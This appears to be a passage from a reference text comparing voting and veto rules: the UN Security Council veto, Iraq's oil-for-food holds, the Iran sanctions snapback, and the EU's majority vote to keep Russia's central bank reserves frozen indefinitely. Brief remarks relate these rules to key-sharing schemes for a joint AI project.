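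Abstaining lets permanent members allow a resolution to pass without endorsing it. China and Russia did so in 2011 with the resolution that authorised the use of force in Libya. In an 85 percent vote at the IMF or a scheme based on key shares, abstaining has the same effect as refusing. Requiring a key share from each of the five permanent members would therefore bring back the literal reading of Article 27, under which all five must concur.

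### How often members use the veto

Permanent members had cast 320 publicly recorded vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

| | All vetoes | On applications for UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
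| Total | 320 | 60 | 88 |

Russia and China jointly vetoed another draft in September 2026, and Russia vetoed the Western Sahara draft in October, so Russia has now cast at least 158 vetoes and China at least 23.

Each permanent member's use of the veto reflects how often it expects to be outvoted. In the UN's first two decades, most members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union used the veto frequently while the United States never did. Decolonisation changed the membership, and the United States cast its first veto in 1970. Security Council Report finds that the United States has since used the veto most often to protect Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China. France and the United Kingdom cast their last vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama.

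The totals understate the veto's influence, because a credible veto threat can keep a draft from reaching a vote. Security Council Report's *The Security Council in 2026* (2026) counts only one vetoed draft in the first half of the year, on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain and the United States had also prepared a draft on clearing mines from the strait, which apparently had 138 co-sponsors among UN members. They never put it to a vote because China and Russia would probably have vetoed it. The Council also did not vote in those six months on any draft about Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the occupied Palestinian territory.

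The Council's members now agree less often. The Council adopted 84 percent of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, compared with 61 percent in 2025 and 57 percent in the first half of 2026. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991.

### A debate after every veto

In April 2022 the UN General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. All 193 UN members have a vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors. The proposal appealed to these three Western powers because Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and vetoed a draft resolution about the invasion.

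The vetoing country goes to the top of the speakers' list. It does not have to speak, but every vetoing country had done so by the end of 2025. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto. After the debate of 1 October 2026 on Russia and China's veto in September, the Assembly's president was due to send the Council a summary, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

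The debates have not clearly deterred vetoes. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, more than in any year since 1986. Governments have had to defend their vetoes in public, which has some value, but Russia and the United States had long been willing to do that.

Other initiatives ask for voluntary restraint. By March 2026, 130 states had signed a code of conduct pledging not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end mass atrocities, and 107 had backed a French and Mexican declaration on the same subject. Of the permanent members, only France and the United Kingdom support the code, and only France supports the declaration. Both countries had stopped using the veto before they pledged restraint.

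Abolishing or limiting the veto would require a Charter amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones. allAfrica's *Reform, or Lose Trust* (2026) reports that governments called for reform again at the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. They can outvote the permanent members there by a wide margin, but any permanent member can block an amendment by refusing to ratify it, just as the United States can block changes to its own veto at the IMF.

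### Iraq's oil money under two rules

The Council applied two very different voting rules to Iraq's oil revenue. It banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. As the humanitarian situation worsened, it created the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil from December 1996. Buyers had to pay into an escrow account under UN control at the New York branch of a French bank, Banque Nationale de Paris. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme, which ended in 2003.

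Most of the money was for food, medicine and repairs. The Iraqi government negotiated a contract with a supplier, and the supplier's government sent it to a sanctions committee of all fifteen Council members. The committee worked by consensus. If nobody objected within a short period, the bank could pay the supplier from the account once the goods arrived. Any member could place a hold on the contract, without a vote or a time limit, and the money then stayed in the account.

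This in effect replaced the Council's five vetoes with fifteen. In practice the United States, sometimes joined by the United Kingdom, placed nearly all the holds, because it was worried about goods with possible military uses, which could include water pumps, chemicals and trucks. By the spring of 2002, contracts worth more than $5 billion were on hold. Veto statistics leave out these holds, and the UN's official veto list, Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, contains no veto on Iraq between 1990 and 2003.

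Critics argued that the holds delayed the repair of Iraq's water and electricity supplies, while the American government replied that Saddam Hussein would have used the goods to rebuild his weapons programmes. In May 2002 the Council changed the default so that UN experts would check each contract against a list of goods with potential military uses. Contracts for anything else would go ahead and be paid for without the committee's approval, though members could still stop the goods that worried them.

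The holds also did little about corruption. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that Saddam's government had extracted about $1.8 billion in surcharges and kickbacks from the companies it traded with. UN officials said they had warned the committee about suspicious prices in about seventy contracts, and no member had held up any of them for that reason. Each member could block any contract, but looked mainly for the risks that mattered to it.

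A share of the oil money, at first 30 percent and later 25, went to the UN Compensation Commission, which paid people, companies and governments for losses caused by the invasion of Kuwait. The Security Council set up the commission in May 1991 on the basis of a report by the UN Secretary-General. The commission's Governing Council had the same fifteen member states as the Security Council, but under the report nine votes were enough for most decisions and the permanent members had no veto. The ten elected members could therefore have approved an award even if all five permanent members had opposed it.

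Under the exception in the report, decisions on how to ensure that Iraq paid into the fund required consensus. If members could not agree, any of them could refer the question to the Security Council, where the veto applied. The permanent members therefore kept their veto over how the fund got its money, although they had given it up over individual payments from the fund.

By its final payment in January 2022, the commission had paid out $52.4 billion, about 15 percent of what claimants had asked for. Its members normally decided by consensus, although the rules did not require it, and the Security Council's politics still affected their decisions. In 2000, Russia and France had reservations about an award of almost $16 billion to Kuwait's national oil company. The members approved it as part of a compromise that cut the commission's share of Iraq's oil revenue from 30 to 25 percent. If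 either country had held a veto, it could have demanded much more.

The commission's task was easier because the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable and panels of experts assessed the claims. The Governing Council mainly had to approve the panels' recommendations and decide the order of payment. It also helped that none of the money belonged to a permanent member.

### The Iran snapback, step by step

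The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a different way round the veto. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The United States and its European allies worried about what would happen if Iran broke the deal, because new sanctions would normally need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

Sanctions with no end date create the opposite situation, because lifting them requires a resolution that any permanent member can veto. David Caron, an American legal scholar, called this the "reverse veto" in 1993, when it let the United States and the United Kingdom control how long the sanctions on Iraq would last. The snapback in resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, was designed to use the same effect. Once a participant in the Iran nuclear deal complains, the Council votes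 on whether to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions return if the vote fails.

Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes the procedure and what happened at each stage.

| Stage | Rule | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" | France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August |
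| First ten days | Any Council member may submit a draft to continue the relief | No member submitted the required draft |
| After ten days | If nobody has, the Council president must submit one and put it to a vote | South Korea, as president, introduced a draft on 8 September; the Council voted on 19 September |
| End of thirty days | Unless the Council has adopted the draft, the earlier sanctions resume | The sanctions resumed on 27 September at 8 pm in New York, which was midnight GMT |

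The deal also provided for a dispute procedure of up to 35 days before any notice to the Council. Whether the three European countries had completed it later became part of the argument. Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* quotes the British ambassador as saying that triggering the snapback requires nothing more than a notice from a participant. The participant only has to believe there has been a serious breach, and the Council does not first vote on whether it is right.

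After the notice, a veto could no longer protect Iran, because the draft before the Council was one to keep the sanctions lifted. To pass it, Russia and China needed nine votes and the agreement of the United States, France and the United Kingdom. France or the United Kingdom could also have restored the sanctions alone, by giving notice and then vetoing the draft. Germany could give notice too, but it had no veto and depended on other members to defeat the draft.

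On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so no veto was necessary, though some reports described the result as a Western veto.

Russia and China then proposed a draft resolution that would have extended the deal and resolution 2231 for six months, until 18 April 2026. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) explains that Western members objected because the draft asked for no concessions from Iran. The United Nations record of the 26 September meeting shows that the draft received the same four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned the following evening.

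### Who may give notice, and until when

The snapback had been disputed before, in August 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to trigger it despite having left the deal in 2018. Most other Council members dismissed the notice because the United States was no longer a participant. The resolution gave great power to any single participant without saying clearly enough how a country would stop being one. A group of key-holders would face the same difficulty if one of them left the project on bad terms and kept its share.

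The snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear file under resolution 2231. Russia was due to take over the Council presidency at the start of October. The Europeans therefore had to use the snapback by the end of August or risk losing it.

Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran*, Iran replied with a proposal to begin removing the uranium from its bombed nuclear facilities, but only after the United States promised not to attack again. Iran also wanted the Council to lift all sanctions and abolish the snapback before it diluted any of the uranium. European diplomats did not consider the offer serious. The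 deadline had strengthened the Europeans' threat to restore sanctions, but it also meant that they could not keep the threat in reserve.

### Sanctions without a committee

The snapback worked as intended, in that Russia and China could not stop it, but both countries refuse to accept the result. They had argued in a joint letter with Iran that the European notice was "null and void", partly because the Europeans had kept some of their own sanctions and had followed the United States after it left the deal. Russia also maintains that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue is therefore no longer on the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Britain maintains that six earlier resolutions have been in force again since 28 September 2025, according to a United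 Nations transcript.

The legal argument has practical consequences because the sanctions depend on other decisions that the snapback does not cover. The 1737 Committee, made up of Council members and named after the resolution that created it, is supposed to supervise the sanctions on Iran. It needs a chair, and Council members choose the chairs of all their committees together, by consensus. China and Russia do not recognise the 1737 Committee, so in the first half of 2026 the Council had no chairs for any of its committees or working groups, including those that supervise sanctions on other countries. By August this was the longest such gap since records began in 1979, according to Security Council Report. The Council's rotating presidency handled only the most urgent work.

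The dispute came to a vote in September 2026, just after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, voted to refer Iran to the Council again. The day after the board's vote, Russia and China opposed a push to revive the Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The United States then asked the Council to renew the mandate of the experts meant to monitor compliance. On 17 September eleven members voted in favour, Somalia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft.

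The veto made little immediate difference to monitoring because there had never been any. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General had proposed members for the panel a year earlier, but they were never approved. The committee has no fixed term and still formally exists, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Western governments could monitor the sanctions themselves, as they and some allies began to do for North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in 2024.

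The sanctions require governments to freeze certain Iranian assets and stop arms sales to Iran. The Council holds none of these assets and cannot freeze them itself. European governments have put the measures back into their own law. Russia and China say they have no obligation to do so, and nobody can force them to.

The four questions from the start of this reference bring out how far the three arrangements differ.

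| | Iraqi goods contracts (before May 2002) | Awards to victims of Iraq's invasion | Iran's relief from sanctions, after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can release | All fifteen members, by not objecting | Any nine of fifteen | Nine of fifteen, with no permanent member against |
| Who can block | Any one member | Any seven members | Any permanent member, or any seven members |
| Default outcome | Money stays in the account | Claim stays unpaid | Sanctions return and assets freeze |
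| Custodian | A commercial bank, for the UN | The UN, through the commission | Banks and governments in many countries |

The rule for Iran differs from the Council's normal rule only in the question put to the vote. The European Union later changed the default in a similar way for Russia's frozen reserves.

### The price of membership, or a source of paralysis

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan, Germany and Italy left it in the 1930s. All five permanent members have stayed in the UN for more than eighty years. Nuclear deterrence and habit may explain part of this, and no one can know what would have happened without a veto. But the Soviet Union was outvoted so regularly in the early years that it would have had good reason to leave if a majority could have imposed sanctions on it. The veto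 also prevents the Council from ordering military action against a nuclear-armed state, which is probably its most valuable function.

In 1945 the five countries defended the veto by pointing to the danger of having to fight for a decision they had opposed. That argument supports a narrower veto than the one they obtained. They have cast 60 vetoes on applications for membership, where no troops were at stake, and each can also veto a candidate for Secretary-General. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto for more than 35 years, but they have shown no sign of giving it up. They apparently value it as insurance for extreme cases, and a veto restricted to such cases might have been enough to persuade them to join.

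The evidence that vetoes paralyse the Council is strong for the wars in Syria and Ukraine, where Russia vetoed repeatedly and the Council could do little, but weaker for the Council's work in general. Even in 2025 it adopted 44 resolutions, and some vetoed drafts are written to embarrass the permanent members who veto them. The harm a veto does also depends on what happens by default when a resolution fails. Vetoes stopped the Council from acting on Syria and ended a peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, and a veto would have brought back the sanctions on Iran if the vote had been closer. The permanent members had the same legal power each time, but their disagreement harmed different people.

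Both ways round the veto needed the permanent members' consent at the outset, since any of them could have blocked the Compensation Commission in 1991 or the snapback in 2015. They agreed because the task was narrow, the terms were fixed in advance, and the state that stood to lose was not one of them. There is no record of a permanent member making a comparable concession about its own conduct or property. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy with no veto over the punishment of violators, but the Soviet Union did not agree. A joint AI project that kept its weights on a great power's territory would need its host to make this more difficult kind of concession.

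## The European Union: qualified majority voting and Russia's frozen reserves

The European Union (EU) passes most of its laws without giving any member, even Germany, a veto. Ministers from the 27 members vote in the Council of the European Union, and a law with enough support there also binds the governments that opposed it. But foreign policy, taxation and a few other subjects still require unanimity, so any government can block those decisions.

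In December 2025 the EU's members used a majority vote to remove a veto over the roughly €210 billion of Russian central bank reserves that the EU had frozen in 2022. Until then, a single government could have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it. Releasing the money now takes at least fifteen governments and a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### Fifteen members and 65 percent of the population

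The normal rule is a double majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 15 of the 27 members (55 percent), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. About 80 percent of EU legislation passes this way.

Any thirteen members can block a law, because the remaining fourteen are one short of the fifteen required. This includes the thirteen smallest, which have less than a tenth of the population. Members with more than 35 percent of the population can also block a law if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent between them but still need a fourth country, which could be Malta, with 0.1 percent.

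Under qualified majority voting, a minister who abstains in effect votes no, as in an 85 percent vote at the IMF. If Germany abstains, nearly 19 percent of the EU's population does not count towards the majority. When the EU requires unanimity, an abstention does not block a decision, so a government can let it pass without voting for it.

Most proposals come from the Commission. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, the first threshold rises to 72 percent of members, or 20 of 27, so any eight can block it. The Council also needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes. The Commission has no vote, but these rules give it a good deal of control over what a majority can adopt.

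The double majority is far easier to reach than unanimity. If every coalition of member states is equally likely, about one in eight would win under the double majority, based on an approximation from current populations. If all 27 members had to vote yes, one in 134 million would win. These figures compare the two rules and do not predict how often laws pass.

Governments have kept unanimity for the subjects on which they least want to be outvoted, including sanctions, taxation, the EU's seven-year budget, the admission of new members and treaty changes. Ovadek's *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* records vetoes by Hungary or Slovakia on sanctions, aid and human rights between December 2024 and June 2025.

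### How governments came to accept defeat

The founding treaty of 1957 already provided for majority votes. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, so its Banzhaf index was zero. All the other members had an even number of votes, so any coalition without Luxembourg had at least 12 votes or at most 10. Luxembourg's lack of voting power mattered little at first, because the treaty kept many important decisions under unanimity until January 1966.

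Half a year before that date, President de Gaulle withdrew France's ministers from the Council. The immediate dispute was over funding farm policy, but he also objected to the coming majority votes. France's seat stayed empty until the six governments reached a settlement in Luxembourg in January 1966. They agreed that when a member's very important interests were at stake, they would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that in such cases discussion had to continue until all six agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement.

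The Luxembourg compromise never became part of the treaties, and no court could enforce it. It still gave each member something close to a veto for nearly two decades, because governments hesitated to outvote a partner that might later outvote them. Its authority weakened in May 1982, when Britain invoked it to block a decision on farm prices, hoping to gain leverage in a separate argument over its budget contribution, and the others voted anyway. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, then moved most laws for the single market to majority voting. Margaret Thatcher's government agreed because individual vetoes were delaying a market it wanted.

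The next dispute was over the size of a blocking minority. Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, members needed 23 votes to block a law. Keeping the threshold for passing laws at about 70 percent of votes in the larger Council raised this to 26, but Britain wanted to stay at 23. In 1994, ministers meeting in Ioannina, Greece, agreed that if members with 23 to 25 votes opposed a law, the Council would spend a reasonable time looking for a version that fewer opposed before it could vote.

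The Treaty of Nice prepared the EU for its eastern enlargement by adding conditions for passing a law, which now needed a majority of the members and about 74 percent of the weighted votes. Any member could also ask for a check that the majority represented at least 62 percent of the population, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg-based archive on European integration. Poland and Spain got 27 votes each to Germany's 29, though each had only about half its population. By one calculation, only about 2 percent of possible coalitions could pass a law under these rules in a Council of 27.

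In November 2014 the Treaty of Lisbon replaced the voting weights with the present double majority, which Poland had resisted for years. Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* calculated that Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia together had almost two-thirds of a blocking minority under the old rules but only a little over a third under the new ones. In return for accepting the change, Poland obtained a stronger version of the Ioannina delay. Until the end of March 2017, any member could also request a vote under the old rules, according to Poptcheva and Devaney (2014).

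Under the current delay clause, members that make up at least 55 percent of a blocking minority can ask the Council to keep looking for a solution, as EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* explains. Measured by population, the threshold is 55 percent of 35 percent, or 19.25 percent, which Germany just misses on its own. A simple majority of members can end the delay, so the group can postpone a decision but not veto it. In 1966, France had claimed a right to unlimited discussion, which worked as a veto.

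### How often ministers are outvoted

Ministers are rarely outvoted. Between 1999 and 2016, British ministers voted for 2,466 EU laws, abstained on 70 and voted against 56. The political scientists Sara Hagemann and Simon Hix found that Britain was in the minority in 12.3 percent of votes between 2009 and 2015, up from 2.6 percent in the previous five years. That was the highest share of any government, but Britain was still on the winning side in about seven of every eight votes.

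Wimmel, in *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union*, examined every Council vote from 2010 to 2023. The title refers to a Brussels nickname for abstaining, which German governments often do when their coalition parties disagree. Germany lost less often than Britain, Hungary and Poland, but it did surprisingly badly given its advantages in avoiding defeat. It also had to apply more laws without its own minister's consent than many other members did.

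Disagreement has become more common. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) finds that the share of unanimous votes recovered during the pandemic and early in the war in Ukraine, then fell again. Hungary was the main dissenter. The losing side varies by subject. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* reports that Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria most often resist the majority on budgets, while Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia do so on migration, civil liberties and the environment.

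These records probably overstate agreement. SWP's *EU Council Monitor*, a German research institute's database of public votes since 2010, does not count abstentions as opposition, even though they make a law harder to pass. More importantly, the Council normally holds a formal vote only when it expects the law to pass, so proposals stopped by a blocking minority do not appear in the voting record. A government that knows it can be outvoted also has a reason to settle early, so the threshold affects even the laws that pass unanimously.

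### A freeze that any member could end

Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, holds about €185 billion of the frozen reserves, and private banks in several countries hold the other €25 billion, according to Liboreiro in *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets*. Russia's central bank had bought bonds through Euroclear, which records who owns securities and passes on the payments. As the bonds matured, the issuers repaid them in cash that Euroclear could not send to Russia. The central bank still has a claim on Euroclear for this money. Euroclear invests it, and the EU directs most of the profit to Ukraine.

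The freeze began as an ordinary sanction that lasted six months at a time, and all 27 governments had to agree to each renewal. In January 2025 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, threatened to block the renewal. He agreed to it a few days before the deadline, after the Commission issued a statement on the security of Hungary's energy supplies.

Continuing the freeze required unanimity, so any one government could end it against the wishes of the other 26. The rule for releasing the money was therefore 1-of-27, the least secure arrangement possible, because anyone who wanted it released had to persuade or pressure only one government.

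By late 2025 the EU also had to worry about the United States, because an American and Russian draft for ending the war contained plans for the reserves. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) describes clauses that would have put the money into American-led projects in Ukraine, with half the profits going to the United States, and into a joint American and Russian investment fund. The freeze was next due for renewal by the end of January 2026. If a friendly government had refused to renew it, the EU would have lost control of the money before negotiations ended.

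### Regulation 2025/2600

*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), adopted on 12 December 2025, prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the reserves and has no expiry date. Its legal basis is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority and gives the European Parliament no vote. By Kreilinger's count, the Council had used the article eleven times between 2010 and 2023, mainly for the pandemic and energy prices, and once more in 2025 for defence loans.

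| | Until December 2025 | Under Regulation 2025/2600 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can release | Any one member, by refusing to renew | 15 of 27 members with 65% of the population, on a Commission proposal |
| Who can keep the money locked | All 27 members together | Any 13 members; four or more with over 35% of the population; or the Commission, by proposing nothing |
| Default outcome | The freeze ends after six months | The freeze continues |
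| Custodian | Euroclear, in Belgium, for most of the money | The same |

The threshold for releasing the reserves rose from 1-of-27 member states to 15-of-27, and those states must also meet a population test. A scheme that only counts key shares has no such test. The members changed the default, as the Security Council had done for Iran with the snapback, so a failed vote now leaves the money frozen.

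As the European Commission pointed out in its proposal, the older sanction continues in parallel and still comes up for renewal every six months. In practice it adds little to the new freeze, because a government that wants the money released can refuse to renew it. Its only effect would be to make fifteen governments that wanted to release the money wait up to six months.

The Commission has a stronger position than any member state. Article 122 requires a Commission proposal, so 20 governments could not release the money on their own initiative. A group of states sharing a key would get the same result by giving the head of their joint organisation an extra share that is always required to use the key.

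The regulation also sets three conditions for ending the ban. Russia must stop its war, it must pay Ukraine enough for reconstruction without economic harm to the EU, and its actions must have "objectively ceased to pose a serious risk" of severe difficulties for the EU's economy. The ban is supposed to end when Russia meets these conditions, but the regulation leaves the Council to amend the text, on a proposal from the Commission. A court might have to decide what happens if the conditions are met and the Council does not act. It is even less clear what happens if the Council ends the ban before they are met, since the majority that wrote the conditions could presumably rewrite them.

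### Was the majority vote lawful?

Orbán called the vote "unlawful" and said it would do irreparable damage to the EU. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, according to Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), but Gros (2025), in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, writes that Hungary and its partners chose not to object. The procedure may explain part of the difference. The Council voted in writing, which according to Kreilinger requires every member's consent, so the two governments may have agreed to a written vote and then lost it.

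Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted in favour but reportedly attached a statement to the minutes, warning of legal and financial consequences beyond this case and saying that it should not be a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Even if all four had joined Hungary and Slovakia in voting no, the six would have represented only about a fifth of the EU's population, enough to use the delay clause but not to block the regulation.

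Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp set out the legal objection in the Verfassungsblog article. Freezing assets is a typical sanction, and the treaties require unanimity for sanctions policy and forbid the Council to get round this procedure by choosing a different legal basis. When a measure has several purposes, EU judges look for the main one. Leichsenring and Popp argue that here it was foreign policy, because the ban repeats the existing sanction almost word for word and came as part of a plan to finance Ukraine. The Council had never based sanctions on Article 122, and its other measures under that article in response to the war had time limits, whereas this one has only a yearly review.

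The Council argues in its defence that the war is also an economic emergency. According to its regulation, the war reduced the median member's growth in 2022 and 2023 by 1.9 percentage points compared with earlier forecasts, and government support against high energy prices came to more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024. If Russia got its reserves back, it would probably spend them on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, which would increase the damage. A Commission spokesperson called the legal basis "reasonable". In a comment on the Verfassungsblog article, Bruno Immanuel Striebel adds that the EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the relevant treaty article in its current form, and has previously allowed laws on other legal bases to pursue foreign policy aims.

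The economic harm is real, but the objection is still serious, because the regulation's conditions for release include Russia withdrawing from the war and paying reparations to another country. Those read more like the terms of a peace settlement than a test of economic recovery. The defence would be easier to accept if the ban had been set to expire after a year or two unless a qualified majority renewed it. That rule would also have removed the single-member veto, although thirteen governments, or four large enough ones, could then have ended the freeze by voting against renewal.

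Leichsenring and Popp consider a Russian lawsuit very unlikely to succeed and see more danger in a lawsuit from an outvoted government. Governments had until March 2026 to challenge the regulation directly. It is unclear whether Hungary or Slovakia did so.

### Belgium's leverage

The regulation kept the money frozen but did not settle whether the EU could use it. The Commission wanted a "reparations loan", in which the EU would borrow the cash from Euroclear in exchange for EU debt and lend the cash to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would formally keep its claim on Euroclear.

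Six-monthly renewals had made this plan very dangerous, because one government could have ended the freeze by blocking a renewal. Euroclear would then have owed Russia the money at once, after lending most of it to the EU. The new regulation greatly reduced that risk. Belgium voted for it but still opposed the loan. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, compared the plan to breaking into an embassy and selling the furniture.

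Liboreiro reports that De Wever set three conditions. All members had to share the financial risk in full, Euroclear needed protection against running out of cash, and the plan had to include the reserves at private banks in other countries. The Commission offered guarantees of €210 billion in two equal parts, but Belgium also wanted cover for possible court awards, and other governments would not sign an open-ended guarantee. The European Central Bank refused to act as a backstop. France, whose banks held an estimated €18 billion of the reserves, did not say publicly whether it would contribute them.

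The other governments could formally have gone ahead without Belgium's consent. In the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets*, the EU law scholar Dimitri Spieker says that Belgium "had no real veto" because both the loan and the freeze required only a qualified majority, though Kreilinger notes that a related change to the long-term budget needed unanimity under either plan. But diplomats told Liboreiro that overriding Belgium would be politically unsustainable, and Spieker doubts that it would have been compatible with the members' legal duty of solidarity.

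Belgium had influence because the custodian, Euroclear, is a Belgian company under Belgian supervision. Belgian officials and courts would have had to help carry out a plan their government considered illegal. De Wever also threatened to sue. If the plan had gone wrong, the first claims would have fallen on Euroclear and the Belgian state, which gave Belgium a believable reason to refuse. A government with the same single vote but none of the reserves would have had a much weaker case. Four other countries held some of the reserves, but none held enough to be indispensable.

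On 15 December the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that using the reserves was the only remaining option, because the EU could not reach the unanimity that joint borrowing required. By the early hours of 19 December, the leaders had agreed to borrow anyway. The EU would raise €90 billion on the markets against its own budget and provide it to Ukraine over two years. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia allowed the plan to pass in exchange for an exemption from its costs, which the other 24 members would bear.

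Gros sees this as the beginning of the end for national vetoes. He estimates that the three governments together save only about €80 million a year, compared with the some €9 billion they receive in net transfers from the EU. But Hungary consented to only one budget change, in return for a modest discount, and the next will again need every government's consent. Belgium had no formal veto but gained more than Hungary, since it got the whole plan changed.

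Ukraine has to repay the €90 billion only if it receives reparations, and the EU reserved the right to use Russia's frozen reserves for repayment. Spieker therefore describes the issue as postponed, not resolved.

### Lawsuits and requests to use the money

Belgium's fear of lawsuits proved justified, at least in Russia. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and in June 2026 Euroclear sued Russia's central bank in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Teraz.sk's *Rusky súd zamietol odvolanie Euroclear v prípade zmrazených aktív* (2026) reports that Euroclear lost its appeal in Russia in July, but that the defeat was largely symbolic because Russian courts have no jurisdiction in the EU.

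Regulation 2025/2600 already bars EU courts from enforcing such rulings. The Council went further in July 2026 with a regulation that lets it prohibit Russian parties from asking for recognition of Russian judgments. The central bank has challenged this as interference in its case against Euroclear, according to the Russian magazine Profile (2026). The remaining danger is that Russia could look for a friendlier court outside the EU, in a country where Euroclear has assets.

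The central bank is also contesting the freeze itself before the EU's General Court. It argues that the regulation violates its property rights, its access to justice and its immunity as a state institution, and that the Council needed unanimity (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*). Leichsenring and Popp make a similar argument about unanimity. In October the court allowed twelve governments, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to join the case on the Council's side. The governments listed by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) include Germany, France and Poland, but not Belgium.

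On 9 September, the General Court dismissed a separate case in which Orbán's government had challenged the use of income from the reserves for military aid to Ukraine. Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine* reports that the other members had left Hungary out of the vote on this use because it was not contributing to the aid. The dispute involved about €1.4 billion, according to *EU Court rejects Hungary's lawsuit against use of revenues from Russian assets*. The ruling does not decide whether Article 122 was the right basis for the freeze, because it concerned a different measure.

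By then Orbán was out of office. He had lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who took over in early May, according to The Star's *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release* (2026). The government most likely to have ended the freeze was gone less than five months after the members changed the rule. The change still had a purpose, because Slovakia had also opposed the regulation and any of the 27 members could elect a government that wants the money released.

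Four governments still want to spend the money and asked in August to reopen the debate, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) reports that a few days earlier, a senior EU official had seen no interest in this among the members. Ukraine's president asked for another €70 billion at a summit in October. Afterwards, De Wever said he was certain that the Commission would not propose using the reserves, and criticised the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, for saying that he wanted to "take that money", according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). De Wever had warned the other leaders that such language could have legal consequences.

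*EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026) reports that on 18 November the Commission proposed another loan instead, this time of €45 billion. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said the same day that bringing the reserves into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible". In early December the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged there had been no progress on the issue, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026).

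The members now also have a financial interest in keeping the reserves frozen. In 2024 the EU and its G7 partners agreed to lend Ukraine €45 billion, to be repaid mostly from income on the reserves. The Russian outlet Lenta.ru (2026) puts that income at roughly €3 billion to €4 billion a year and quotes a Commission spokesman who said in November that the EU intends to recover its money this way. At that rate, repaying €45 billion would take 11 to 15 years, even without interest. If the Council released the reserves earlier, it would have to find another way to repay the loan.

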